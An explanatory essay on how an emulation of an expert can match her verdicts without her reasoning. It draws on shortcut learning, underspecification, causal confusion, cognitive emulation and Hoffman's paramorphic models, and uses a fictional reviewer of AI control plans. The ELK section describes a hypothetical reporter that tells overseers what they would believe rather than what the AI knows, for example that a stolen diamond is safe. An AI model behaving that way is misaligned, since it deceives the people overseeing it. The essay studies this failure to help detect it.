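# Matching an expert's conclusions without matching the reasoning behind them

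## What it means to share a conclusion but not the reasoning

A system that imitates an expert may reproduce the expert's conclusions without the reasoning that led to them. The missing reasoning may go unnoticed as long as the questions stay much the same. It matters more when people use the system on questions the expert never considered, as some researchers in AI safety (the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm) have proposed.

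An *emulation* is a system built to answer as a particular person, or a particular kind of expert, would. *Verdict agreement* is how often two judges, which can be people or machines, reach the same final conclusion on the same questions. It is simple to measure by giving both judges the same questions and counting the matches. *Reasoning agreement* is how far two judges use the same evidence, considerations and steps to reach their conclusions. Measuring it requires some view of what happens between the question and the answer.

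### One verdict, two rules

Ruth, a fictional safety researcher, reviews plans for controlling advanced AI systems. For each plan, she assumes that training has gone wrong, that the system is working against its operators, and that it will find any gap they have left. She rejects the plan if it fails under these worst-case assumptions. A company builds an emulation of Ruth from her old reviews. The emulation rejects any plan that lacks a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that the system will stay within stated limits.

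Ruth and the emulation agree almost perfectly on the old reviews. Most of the plans Ruth saw had no proof and also failed in the worst case, and the few that had proofs came from people who had considered the worst case too. Then a plan with no mathematics proposes running the system on an isolated machine and letting out a single yes or no per question, which people then check by other means. Ruth accepts it because even a hostile system could do little through such a narrow channel. The emulation rejects it because it has no proof. Another plan contains a flawless proof, but the proof assumes that the system will only meet situations like those in its training. Ruth rejects this plan because the worst case breaks that assumption, but the emulation accepts it. Accepting a bad plan is more dangerous than rejecting a good one, and nothing in the old reviews showed that the emulation would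 do so.

Judges who reach the same verdict can differ in the evidence they consult. Ruth studies what a plan assumes about the system, while the emulation looks for a theorem and could skip the rest. Judges can also weigh the same evidence differently. Another emulation might examine both the assumptions and the proof, as Ruth does, but let the proof outweigh a doubtful assumption. They can also differ in the order and validity of their steps. An emulation might decide to reject a plan first and then search for a failure to justify the decision. It might also infer that a plan is unsafe because nobody has proved it safe, which is a bad inference even when the plan is unsafe and Ruth has rejected it too.

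Differences in reasoning are easy to miss. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that several research groups have modelled people's moral choices as a weighted sum of features without testing whether people decide that way. When interviewers asked people how they would allocate donor kidneys, many described rules with thresholds, which a weighted sum does not capture.

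How closely the steps must match depends on the level of description. Nobody expects an emulation to copy Ruth's neurons. Keswani and colleagues note that cognitive scientists have never settled on one right level, and that "how I think" can refer to anything from neural activity to the values behind a decision. They lean towards the features that a person consciously weighs in a given decision, partly because clinicians in earlier studies looked for a match at that level. Ruth's worst-case test is at that level too.

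### Stated and operative reasoning

*Stated reasoning* is the reasons a person or model gives for a conclusion. *Operative reasoning* is the process that produced the conclusion, whether or not anyone stated it. Keswani and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who explicitly values educational diversity but whose choices strongly favour degrees from elite universities. Similarly, Ruth says and believes that she judges every plan by its worst case, but a close look at her reviews might show that she goes easier on colleagues she respects.

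"Matching Ruth's reasoning" can therefore mean two things. An emulation that follows her published principles would copy her stated reasoning and be stricter with her friends than she is. An emulation that captures the process behind her verdicts would copy her operative reasoning, including her favouritism. Predicting Ruth's next review requires the operative reasoning. Keswani and colleagues want systems that act on a person's behalf to follow the reasoning that the person endorses. They suggest showing users any conflict between their principles and their choices, then asking whether the model or the decision should change.

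The same paper lists methods from cognitive science that could supplement asking people how they decide, including eye-tracking, thinking aloud, and "information boards", which hide each fact until the participant chooses to look at it. Language models' accounts of their own reasoning can also be unreliable. The paper cites Barez and colleagues (2025), who found that the step-by-step rationales these models write often diverge from the computation behind the answer. An emulation could write a worst-case argument in Ruth's style under every rejection even if it decided only by checking for theorems.

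### Shortcuts

A *cue* is any feature of a question that a human or machine judge can use to reach a verdict. Questions are *familiar* if they resemble those that an emulation's makers used to build or test it, and *new* if they differ in topic or in which features occur together. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives right answers on familiar questions by using a cue that becomes unreliable on new ones. The emulation's reliance on proofs is a shortcut.

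Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the idea its present form in machine learning. They brought together failures that researchers had been studying under separate names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In their simplest demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but once position no longer indicated the shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned positions and ignored shapes. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the test that kept the original layout. Many different rules can likewise fit one expert's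 past verdicts.

Another of their cases is closer to expert judgement. A classifier detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals it had not seen. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Its predictions for the original hospitals had been reasonably good although it had learned little about the disease.

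Geirhos and colleagues attribute the surprise at such results to what they call the "same strategy assumption", the tacit belief that human-like performance implies a human-like method. Psychologists who study animals have encountered this assumption too. Geirhos and colleagues tell a story in which rats appeared to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters discovered that the rats were smelling the paint.

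A different method need not be a shortcut, since two mathematicians can give different valid proofs of the same theorem. Geirhos and colleagues also acknowledge that copying the human rule is sometimes the wrong goal, for instance in medicine, where designers may want to improve on human performance. Whether an emulation of Ruth answers as she would is therefore a separate question from whether its answer is right.

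With imitated researchers, both questions become hard to settle just where the imitation would be most useful. Emulating Ruth is attractive because she has limited hours and a long queue of plans, including kinds of plan that nobody has invented yet. For those, she has given no verdict to compare with the emulation's, and often nobody knows the right answer either. We have only the record of past agreement, which gives some reason to trust the emulation on a new kind of plan if it follows Ruth's rule and the rule is a good one, but is a poor guide if it follows a shortcut. Only measurement can show how faithful existing emulations of researchers are.

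### Conjecture's cognitive emulation proposal

One response is to design systems from the start to reason as people do. Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in 2022, made this its main safety proposal in February 2023 under the name cognitive emulation, or CoEm. The company wanted any AI it built to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are".

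Conjecture proposed to emulate thought processes rather than simulate brains, and called this "logical" emulation. A component could run on a neural network or on ordinary code, provided that its outputs matched what a human mind would logically do and that nothing unaccounted for happened in the background. Conjecture used "Magic" to mean computation that works without anyone understanding how, and it wanted to keep the amount small and track where it remained. It contrasted logical emulation with the older idea of copying a particular person's brain into software. People might trust such a copy because they trust the copying, but the copy would still be a black box. Conjecture wanted a system that people could understand directly.

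The purpose was to keep capabilities within predictable bounds. Conjecture argued that human thinking is familiar, not that humans are inherently safe. People know roughly where human thinking works and how badly it can fail, and existing laws are implicitly designed around human-level abilities. A system confined to that range should, when in doubt, fail in human ways. The company hoped to use such systems to accelerate research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. A commenter under the post disputed the claim that people know how to build safe systems out of humans, pointing to corporations, and even AI safety organisations, that race ahead with little restraint. The objection has force, since a faithful copy of human reasoning would also copy its failings.

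Conjecture withheld most of the technical detail, saying that other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. That left open how engineers would establish that a component reasons as a human does. The post's litmus test is whether CoEms could replace the humans in any scheme without drastic changes in behaviour, which does not directly test their reasoning. A review panel that replaced Ruth with her emulation would carry on as before until the plan for the isolated machine turned up. The proposal also does not settle whether to copy what people say they do or what they actually do.

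Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published some months later, is a little more concrete. It describes libraries of small modules for human-level tasks, with language models in a limited role, a person in the loop, and steps that users can read and edit. If the software executes the steps it displays, its stated reasoning matches its actual reasoning at the level of the workflow, though the two may still differ inside each language model.

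The idea then became less prominent. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), which also circulates as *On Carcinogenic Complexity, Software Senescence and Cognitive Provenance*, treats AI chiefly as a problem of software engineering. It places cognitive emulation in the fifth and last phase of its plan, among matters "worth speculating" about. One milestone would be to distil the proof techniques that mathematicians mostly pass on by word of mouth into reusable software. The essay leaves an account of what human cognition is, and how to achieve it, "for another day".

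There has been little public sign of work on the proposal since. In mid-2026 Conjecture's *Our Story* still presented cognitive emulation as the company's roadmap, but the newest article it listed was the December 2024 essay. Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US Executive Director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risk of extinction from AI. According to his ControlAI profile page, *Connor Leahy*, he now concentrates on policy.

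### Whether people want an AI that reasons as they do

Keswani and colleagues ask for something similar, but their concern is whether people will be willing to rely on AI at all. They argue that many people prefer an AI that reasons as they themselves would with enough time and information, and that reports its reasoning truthfully, especially when the stakes are high. Keswani and colleagues call this cognitive alignment. They think machine learning researchers should know how to provide it, but do not claim that it is always best.

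The researchers found no earlier work that had asked users the question directly, so they surveyed 150 people in the United States through Prolific, a recruitment platform, and excluded eight who finished unusually fast or slowly. Participants read descriptions of three imaginary systems. A "Process-Hidden AI" could not accurately explain how it reached its output. A "Machine-Reasoning AI" explained itself accurately but reasoned in ways that could feel foreign. A "Human-Reasoning AI" also explained itself accurately, and its designers meant it to approach the problem as a thoughtful, informed person would. The researchers told participants to assume that all three were equally accurate overall.

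Most participants (86.6%) said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the Human-Reasoning AI, though that is a low bar. When asked about 16 specific uses, a statistically significant majority chose it for five, including advising on moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical resources, deciding bail and choosing military targets. Participants leaned towards the Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software, assessing investment risk and flagging card fraud.

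The researchers looked more closely at self-driving cars in unavoidable accidents and at kidney allocation. Most participants rated accuracy as essential. Just over a quarter rated it essential that an AI decide "similarly to how you would with sufficient time and information", and about another quarter called that very desirable. Participants also ranked human-like reasoning that they could understand but not modify above machine reasoning that they could both understand and modify. This is the survey's best evidence that people value similarity for itself, since both kinds of reasoning were equally easy to understand.

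Other answers suggest a weaker attachment to shared reasoning. Participants rated, from 0 to 5, how much each of five qualities would affect their trust in low-stakes and high-stakes settings. The rating for deciding like the user was 0.37 points higher when the stakes were high, the smallest increase of the five. The rating for a clear explanation rose by 0.80, and the rating for correcting the user's own systematic errors rose by 0.76. People who want an AI to correct their biases do not want it to copy all of the reasoning that actually drives their decisions. The word "similarly" in the question about deciding is also loose enough that some participants may have been thinking of matching verdicts.

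People mind some differences in reasoning more than others. Keswani and colleagues cite research on military medics, who were willing to delegate triage decisions to a colleague with a different tolerance for personal risk, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership in their own decisions were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favored members of their own group. Keswani and colleagues conclude that an AI might need to match some parts of a person's reasoning strictly and others only roughly.

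The opposing view is that only results matter, so an AI that matches people's judgements has done enough, however it arrives at them. Keswani and colleagues quote Korteling and colleagues, who wrote in 2021 that trust in AI should rest primarily on its "objective performance". Keswani and colleagues agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria and that many applications need no cognitive alignment. But they argue that in some settings people will still want an AI that thinks like them, or would benefit from one. They also reject the objection that human-like reasoning must reduce accuracy, because they see no principled reason why it should and early attempts have not always shown a loss.

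The survey can't show which of these positions is right, because its participants had to assume equal accuracy, and the doubt is about whether accuracy will hold up on new questions. If engineers have tested a system on the kinds of question it will face, or if people can check each answer on its own, as they can check a proof, its results may be all they need. Ruth's emulation meets neither condition, because its makers tested it on her old reviews, and people may discover a wrong verdict on a safety plan only after someone has built the system and relied on the plan.

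## Why past agreement does not settle which rule is being followed

Suppose an emulation reproduces all 100 verdicts in Ruth's archive, and then ten new plans arrive, each needing a yes or a no. Each of the 2^10, or 1,024, ways to answer them fits some rule that also reproduces the archive perfectly. The archive alone gives no reason to favour one of these rules over another, and the same holds for any finite archive and any expert. Most of the 1,024 rules are absurd, and nobody would expect an emulation to follow them. The problem is the rivals to Ruth's rule that are natural enough for a learner to find.

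### What a record of agreement can show

The proof rule that Ruth's emulation follows is one such rival. Suppose that of the 100 archived plans, 84 had no proof and failed in the worst case, 12 had a proof and survived, and 4 survived without a proof. The emulation then agrees with Ruth on 96% of the plans, although a rule that rejected every plan would agree with her on 84%. In all four mismatches, the emulation rejected a plan that Ruth accepted, which looks like caution.

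On a new topic where the cues are independent and each holds half the time, a quarter of the plans have a proof and survive the worst case, and another quarter do neither. Ruth and the emulation agree only on those plans, so agreement falls to 50%, even though neither rule has changed. In another quarter of cases, the emulation accepts a plan that has a proof but fails in the worst case, an error that never occurred in the archive. More generally, if a plan has a proof with probability p and survives the worst case with probability q, and the two are independent, agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Agreement can fall below half on a topic where proofs tend to accompany bad assumptions.

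A record of perfect agreement is weaker evidence that two rules are the same than people tend to think. If the rules differ on a fraction d of cases, the chance that n randomly drawn cases reveal no difference is (1 − d)^n. With d = 0.02 and n = 100, that is 13%. Reducing the chance to 5% takes 149 cases, or about 3,000 if the rules differ on one case in a thousand. Trying several versions makes it more likely that one will have a perfect record by chance. If the makers build 20 emulations that each differ from Ruth on 2% of cases, independently of one another, the chance that at least one matches her on all 100 cases is 94%. Training searches far more than 20 candidates in this way, so engineers test on cases they kept out of training.

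Even a large, properly separate test has a limit, because d describes only the population the cases came from. Thousands of clean cases from Ruth's archive would show that the two rules rarely disagree on plans like those in the archive, but d could still be one half on the new topic.

### Why training may find the shortcut

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is *underspecified* if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data (examples kept back from training but drawn from the same source). If the procedure selects models only by their performance on that data, the model it returns depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training.

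The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.25 a day fits β = 0.5 with D = 4 and β = 0.3 with D = 20 equally well. The first pair implies that about 15% of the population will be ill at the peak, the second about 53%. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so they were fitting the right kind of model. The peaks of their forecasts still differed by orders of magnitude, depending on where the fitting procedure started.

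The same thing happens in large networks. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. All 50 scored close to 75.9% on the standard test, ImageNet, but a typical pair disagreed on 16% of its pictures. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in unusual settings, pairs disagreed on 51%. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories, and pairs disagreed on about 25% of the ImageNet pictures in those categories, so disagreement about doubled between models with nearly the same ImageNet score. Part of the increase comes from lower accuracy, because the classifiers were right only a quarter of the time on ObjectNet and two wrong answers can differ.

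In another experiment, they trained copies of the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, again varying only the seeds. The copies' scores all correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how closely each copy's tendency to associate professions with men or women followed American employment statistics, and those correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Some copies relied on the stereotype much more than others, and the comparison with human ratings did not show which ones.

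D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the wrong rule fits the data better. For example, dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around lesions that worry them, and the marks may reflect things the doctor knew that the photograph does not show. A model that ignored the ink would score worse on such data. In Ruth's archive, the right rule fits better, since the worst-case rule matches all 100 verdicts and the proof rule matches only 96. But the difference is only four cases, and a learner may have other biases strong enough to outweigh them.

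One such leaning is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before complicated ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always came with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to sort the pairs perfectly, but the networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the vehicle made no difference. A later analysis, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), kept only what it ranked as a network's most important components and found that networks also learn the vehicle half. The bias may therefore affect what networks learn less than it affects what they use to answer.

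*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for when a learner drops a simple rule for a more complex one. It treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the data. The description's total length is the number of bits needed to state the rule, plus N times the average number of extra bits needed to correct the rule's errors, where N is the number of examples. Only the second term grows as examples are added.

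Suppose, using invented figures for Ruth's case, that the proof rule takes 50 bits to state and the worst-case rule takes 500. A rule that is right 96% of the time needs about 0.24 bits of correction per review, so over 100 reviews the proof rule needs a total of 74 bits, compared with 500 for the worst-case rule. On this account, the learner keeps the proof rule until it has seen roughly 1,900 reviews. If the archive were more varied and the proof rule were right on only 80% of reviews, the learner would switch after about 620.

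More data is not always safer, though. Marty and colleagues also consider a complicated cue that predicts well in the training data and nowhere else. An emulation with enough of Ruth's reviews might learn to recognise each research group by its phrasing and recall how often that group's plans passed, much as the pneumonia classifier recognised hospitals. Such a cue is too complex to be worth learning from a little data, but with a lot, its predictive gains outweigh its complexity and it displaces the better rule. The researchers tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and networks moved from one cue to another in the order the formula predicted. The emulation's makers could not tell from the size of the archive whether it would learn Ruth's reasoning or one of the two shortcuts.

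In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how *predictive* a cue is (how reliably it indicates the right answer) from how *available* it is (how easily a model can extract it from the input). They built artificial data with two cues and varied each property separately. One cue gave the right answer 90% of the time, and the other 85% of the time but with a signal 64 times as strong. Networks relied on the less predictive cue more than the statistically best classifier would have. This bias grew with the number of layers and was small in purely linear models. For a simplified two-layer case, the researchers proved that the bias is absent from linear networks and present in a common kind of nonlinear network.

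They found the same pattern in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where making one shape larger made a network favour it. The two properties are partly linked in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the true label. In Ruth's archive, a proof is highly available because it has a heading, symbols and a box at the end, whereas no single passage of a plan shows whether the plan would survive a hostile system.

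### When more information makes an imitator worse

Giving the emulation everything Ruth had in front of her may not fix this, because extra information can make imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) showed this, using the example of a network that learns to drive by copying a human driver. If the camera image includes the dashboard, it shows a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off until somebody brakes. A network trained on images without the dashboard has to use the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well.

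In this case, the expert's action causes the cue, but the imitator treats the cue as a cause of the action. De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in several simple control tasks and video games by adding the previous action to the imitator's input. In Pong, the imitator with this extra information predicted the expert's held-out moves better than the one without it, but played worse. They also cite earlier driving simulator results that compared a network that received the car's recent path with one that did not. The network with the history predicted the expert better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

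A review archive contains similar misleading cues. Suppose Ruth writes long comments when she has decided to reject a plan, and the file includes her comments. Their length would predict her verdicts almost perfectly, so an emulation trained on the whole file could score better than one trained only on the plans. But that cue would be missing for a new plan, because Ruth would not have commented on it yet.

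de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train a single network that can act on any subset of the possible cues, find situations in which the different subsets lead to different actions, and ask the expert about those. This needs far fewer questions than asking about everything, but it does need an expert who is available to answer. Where no expert is available, the system can instead try out the candidate policies and see which ones earn a high score, an option that is little use when a bad verdict on a safety plan may take years to show.

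Some dispute this diagnosis and argue that an imitator's small errors lead it into situations the expert never met, where it errs further, whether or not it has mistaken the causes. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reviews the dispute and concludes that the problem remains unsolved whatever it is called, since each known case has needed either its own fix or burdensome questioning of the expert. It also describes a robot controller that can produce part of the correct output by copying its input. Copying solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of further data would remove the shortcut. The problem also arises when systems are not imitating movements. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which systems learned people's goals from their choices between pairs of robot behaviours, and confused causes with correlates even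 after a large number of comparisons.

### Saying what is true and saying what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case in which the two rules match wherever anyone can check. An AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences that seem to end well. In some sequences, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI must have worked out that the theft would happen to predict the image, but the people see only a diamond.

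To find out what the AI knows, its makers add a reporter, a second component that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on easy scenes, where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will be honest about hard ones. Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* translates what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* gives the answer a person would reach from watching the video. On the easy scenes that answer is correct, so the two reporters agree. When the thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

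Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would produce. They look for any plausible case in which a training strategy fails, so their example shows that failure is possible but not how likely it is. But two considerations favor the human simulator over the direct translator. If the people who label the easy scenes ever make mistakes, the human simulator reproduces them and so fits the labels better. It may also be easier to learn. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), which reports on a contest for solutions, considers cases in which simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, since a human simulator would ignore that state. The Center replied that a human simulator could earn the reward without being any more honest, by using the state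 as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

An emulation of Ruth is deliberately designed as a human simulator, so if it works perfectly, it will misjudge every plan that would fool her. On the plans Ruth judges correctly, it gives the same answers as a system that correctly identifies whether a plan is safe, so her record on those plans can't distinguish the two.

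### Weak and strong equivalence

Philosophers and cognitive scientists asked how much matching behaviour can establish long before engineers trained imitators on this scale. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems *weakly equivalent* if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and *strongly equivalent* if they also use the same procedure. Strong equivalence requires an exact match at the level of the program but not of the hardware (*Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a message in a University of Southampton course archive). A child who remembers that seven eights are 56 and a child who adds eight seven times are weakly equivalent. The second child will take longer over bigger sums and make different mistakes, so response times and mistakes can give evidence about the procedure. *Mind Body World*, a cognitive science textbook (Dawson, 2013), discusses weak equivalence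 together with the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge questioning it by text cannot tell it from a person.

Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that no amount of weak equivalence guarantees intelligence. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible. A machine stores the list. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine picks a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It would answer sensibly whatever the judge said, but according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and all the cleverness belongs to the programmers. Block compares the machine to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other.

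Block claims only that some ways of producing the right behaviour disqualify a system from being intelligent. He does not require the system to think as people do. He imagines Martians who behave just like us but whose minds work on different principles, and thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they were intelligent.

Critics have attacked Block's example on different grounds. Hanoch Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows this. Stuart Shieber's blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) summarises his paper arguing that no memorising machine could pass the test. If each word of a conversation had only ten sensible continuations, the machine's list would have to cover 10^100 conversations of 100 words, far more than the number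 of atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, so his point about the concept of intelligence may survive, but the example is less useful as a guide to real machines.

For someone who only wants Ruth's verdicts, a table of her verdicts on every possible plan would be an ideal emulation. It would share none of her reasoning but would always give the verdict she would give. To build it, though, somebody would first have to work out her verdict on every plan. A real emulation has to generalise from a small sample, and the danger in Ruth's case is that it could match her on the archive but not on other plans. Its procedure determines its answers outside the sample, so the procedure matters even to people who care only about verdicts.

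### Whether broad agreement leaves few rivals

A natural objection is that these examples require too little agreement. If an emulation agrees with Ruth on thousands of plans from many different fields, a shortcut would have to work in all of those fields. Every learner also has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to generalise in some ways and not others, which excludes most of the absurd rules that fit an archive. A trainee whose reviews match Ruth's for two years gets plans of her own to review, partly because trainees tend to generalise as other people do.

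Variety does help, and a little of the right kind helps a lot. If ten plans come from a topic where proofs and worst-case safety are independent, the chance that Ruth and her emulation agree on all ten is about one in a thousand. With random plans on which the two rules differ 2% of the time, it would take 342 plans to reach the same assurance. But the makers have to know which cue to vary, or vary it by luck. D'Amour and colleagues' results for a larger image classifier, which had first learned from a much bigger collection of pictures, also support the reply up to a point. Pairs trained with different seeds disagreed on 9% of the ImageNet pictures in the shared categories and 25% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% and 51% for the smaller design. The larger classifiers agreed more on both sets, but they still disagreed much more often on the unfamiliar ObjectNet pictures than on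 the ImageNet ones.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers the most ambitious version of the reply. It proposes that as AI models improve, their internal representations (the lists of numbers into which they turn each input) converge on a common statistical model of reality. Much like the reply about variety, it argues that fewer representations are adequate for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer solutions. The researchers compared 78 vision models by checking whether two models place the same pictures near each other. Models that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models also resembled vision models more closely, although the language models had learned from text and the vision models from images.

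Researchers dispute how much of this convergence would remain under better measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common similarity measures give high scores to unrelated representations when the models are large. Representations made of more numbers resemble each other more by chance, and deeper models give researchers more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to see what score chance alone would give, and most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Models still increasingly agreed about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when it is applied to the best match over all layers,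 so whether overall structure converges remains an open question.

Other evidence suggests that models can have similar representations without reasoning similarly. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that they are most alike while processing the input, before they settle on an answer, and on the hard problems where their reasoning fails. On its measure, models with random weights were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so much of the resemblance comes from their shared design. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared outputs instead. Larger models trained from different seeds became more alike late in training, as one would expect from the hypothesis, but small ones never did. Agreement was weakest on rare words, which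 the models had seen least often.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) comes closest to testing what matching outputs can transfer. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models, differing only in their random seeds, on statements about the geography of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models never saw the cities' coordinates, and all 278 reached nearly the same error. Yang and Park then taught each model to judge angles between pairs of cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, and only 15 models reached 0.30. Models that failed on mixed questions often did as well on unmixed ones as the models that handled both.

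Yang and Park next used one of the best models to teach two poor ones. Training the poor models to match the teacher's outputs raised their agreement with it from 0.81 to about 0.84, but after learning the new task they still scored only about 0.07 on mixed questions. Training them to match the teacher's internal representation raised those scores to 0.28 and 0.27. The models were small, and the output training raised agreement only slightly, so a closer match might have transferred more of the teacher's ability. Copying representations also helped in Pythia, a family of real language models, but only when the researchers copied the deeper layers. In a separate version of the experiment, they supplied the cities' true coordinates, and accuracy on mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. The right representation greatly improved performance on mixed questions, but a good score on familiar questions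 did not show which models had it.

Even if all large models did converge, they might converge on a rule other than Ruth's. Inductive bias reduces the number of rival rules, but it leaves the ones that are easy to learn, and in Ruth's archive the easy rule is the shortcut. Several emulations that learned from the same reviews could then agree about a new plan and all be wrong about her. Something similar happens when AI models get incomplete programming instructions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) asked models for ten solutions to each of a set of tasks whose descriptions left out something important. On one benchmark, all ten programs behaved the same way for between half and nearly three quarters of the tasks, depending on the model. In those cases each model used a single reading of the instructions, often the wrong one, and the agreement among its programs did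 not reveal that other readings were possible.

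## Statistical models that predict experts without reasoning like them

Psychologists were imitating experts with short formulas long before anyone trained an emulation on an archive of reviews. Their results are the strongest evidence that an imitation need not share an expert's reasoning. A typical formula multiplies a few numbers describing each case by fixed weights and adds the results. It can closely predict experts' verdicts even if they do no such sum in their heads, and it often predicts the truth better than they do.

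How well a statistical model of experts predicts the truth depends partly on how good the experts are. In the 1910s, American experts rated ears of corn to predict the size of the crop, and they largely agreed with one another. J. Scott Armstrong's review *Judgmental Bootstrapping* describes a formula that models a typical corn judge. The formula's predictions correlated closely with the judges' predictions but only weakly with the actual yield, because the judges were poor at predicting yield.

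### Hoffman's model of a clinician

Paul Hoffman, a psychologist at the Oregon Research Institute, set out the method for clinical diagnosis. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, has a clinician judge many patients from the same list of cues, such as test scores, and from nothing else. The model is

J = A₁X₁ + A₂X₂ + … + AₖXₖ

where J is the clinician's judgement, each X is the value of a cue, and each A is a fixed weight. Multiple regression, a standard statistical procedure, finds the weights that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to the clinician's judgements. The patients' true conditions play no part in the fitting.

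Two of Hoffman's judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine cues. The formula fitted to each judge's ratings correlated with them at 0.948 for the first judge and 0.829 for the second. Neither judge was fully consistent when rating the same people again some days later. After Hoffman allowed for this inconsistency, the formulas explained essentially all of the variation in the first judge's ratings and left about 18% of the variation in the second judge's unexplained.

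The weights may not show what the judge attended to. Hoffman demonstrated this with a textbook example of a *suppressor*, a cue that improves a prediction although it is unrelated to what is being predicted. Suppose that cue 1 correlates 0.400 with the judgement, cue 2 does not correlate with it, and the two cues correlate 0.707 with each other. With every variable on the same scale, regression gives cue 1 a weight of 0.800 and cue 2 a weight of −0.566. Cue 2 shares some variation with cue 1 that is unrelated to the judgement, so subtracting cue 2 leaves a better predictor. The calculation uses only the three correlations, so cue 2 would get the same weight even if the judge had never seen it.

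Hoffman proposed a different measure, the *relative weight*, which is a cue's regression weight times its correlation with the judgement, divided by R², the share of the variation in the judgements that the whole formula predicts. In the example R² is 0.32, so cue 1 has a relative weight of 0.800 × 0.400 / 0.32 = 1, and cue 2 has a relative weight of 0. This is correct if the clinician never saw cue 2, but a clinician who computed 0.800 times cue 1 minus 0.566 times cue 2, plus some random variation, would produce the same three correlations. Cue 2 would again have a relative weight of 0, although this clinician used it for every patient.

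Hoffman made the more general point with algebra. If X and Y are positive, X + Y and √(X² + Y² + 2XY) are always equal, so even perfect prediction would not show which formula a judge was using. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Aragonite can change over time into calcite, which has the same chemical formula but a different crystal structure, so the formula alone does not distinguish them. Likewise, a *paramorphic model* predicts a judge's verdicts but is not meant to reproduce the process behind them.

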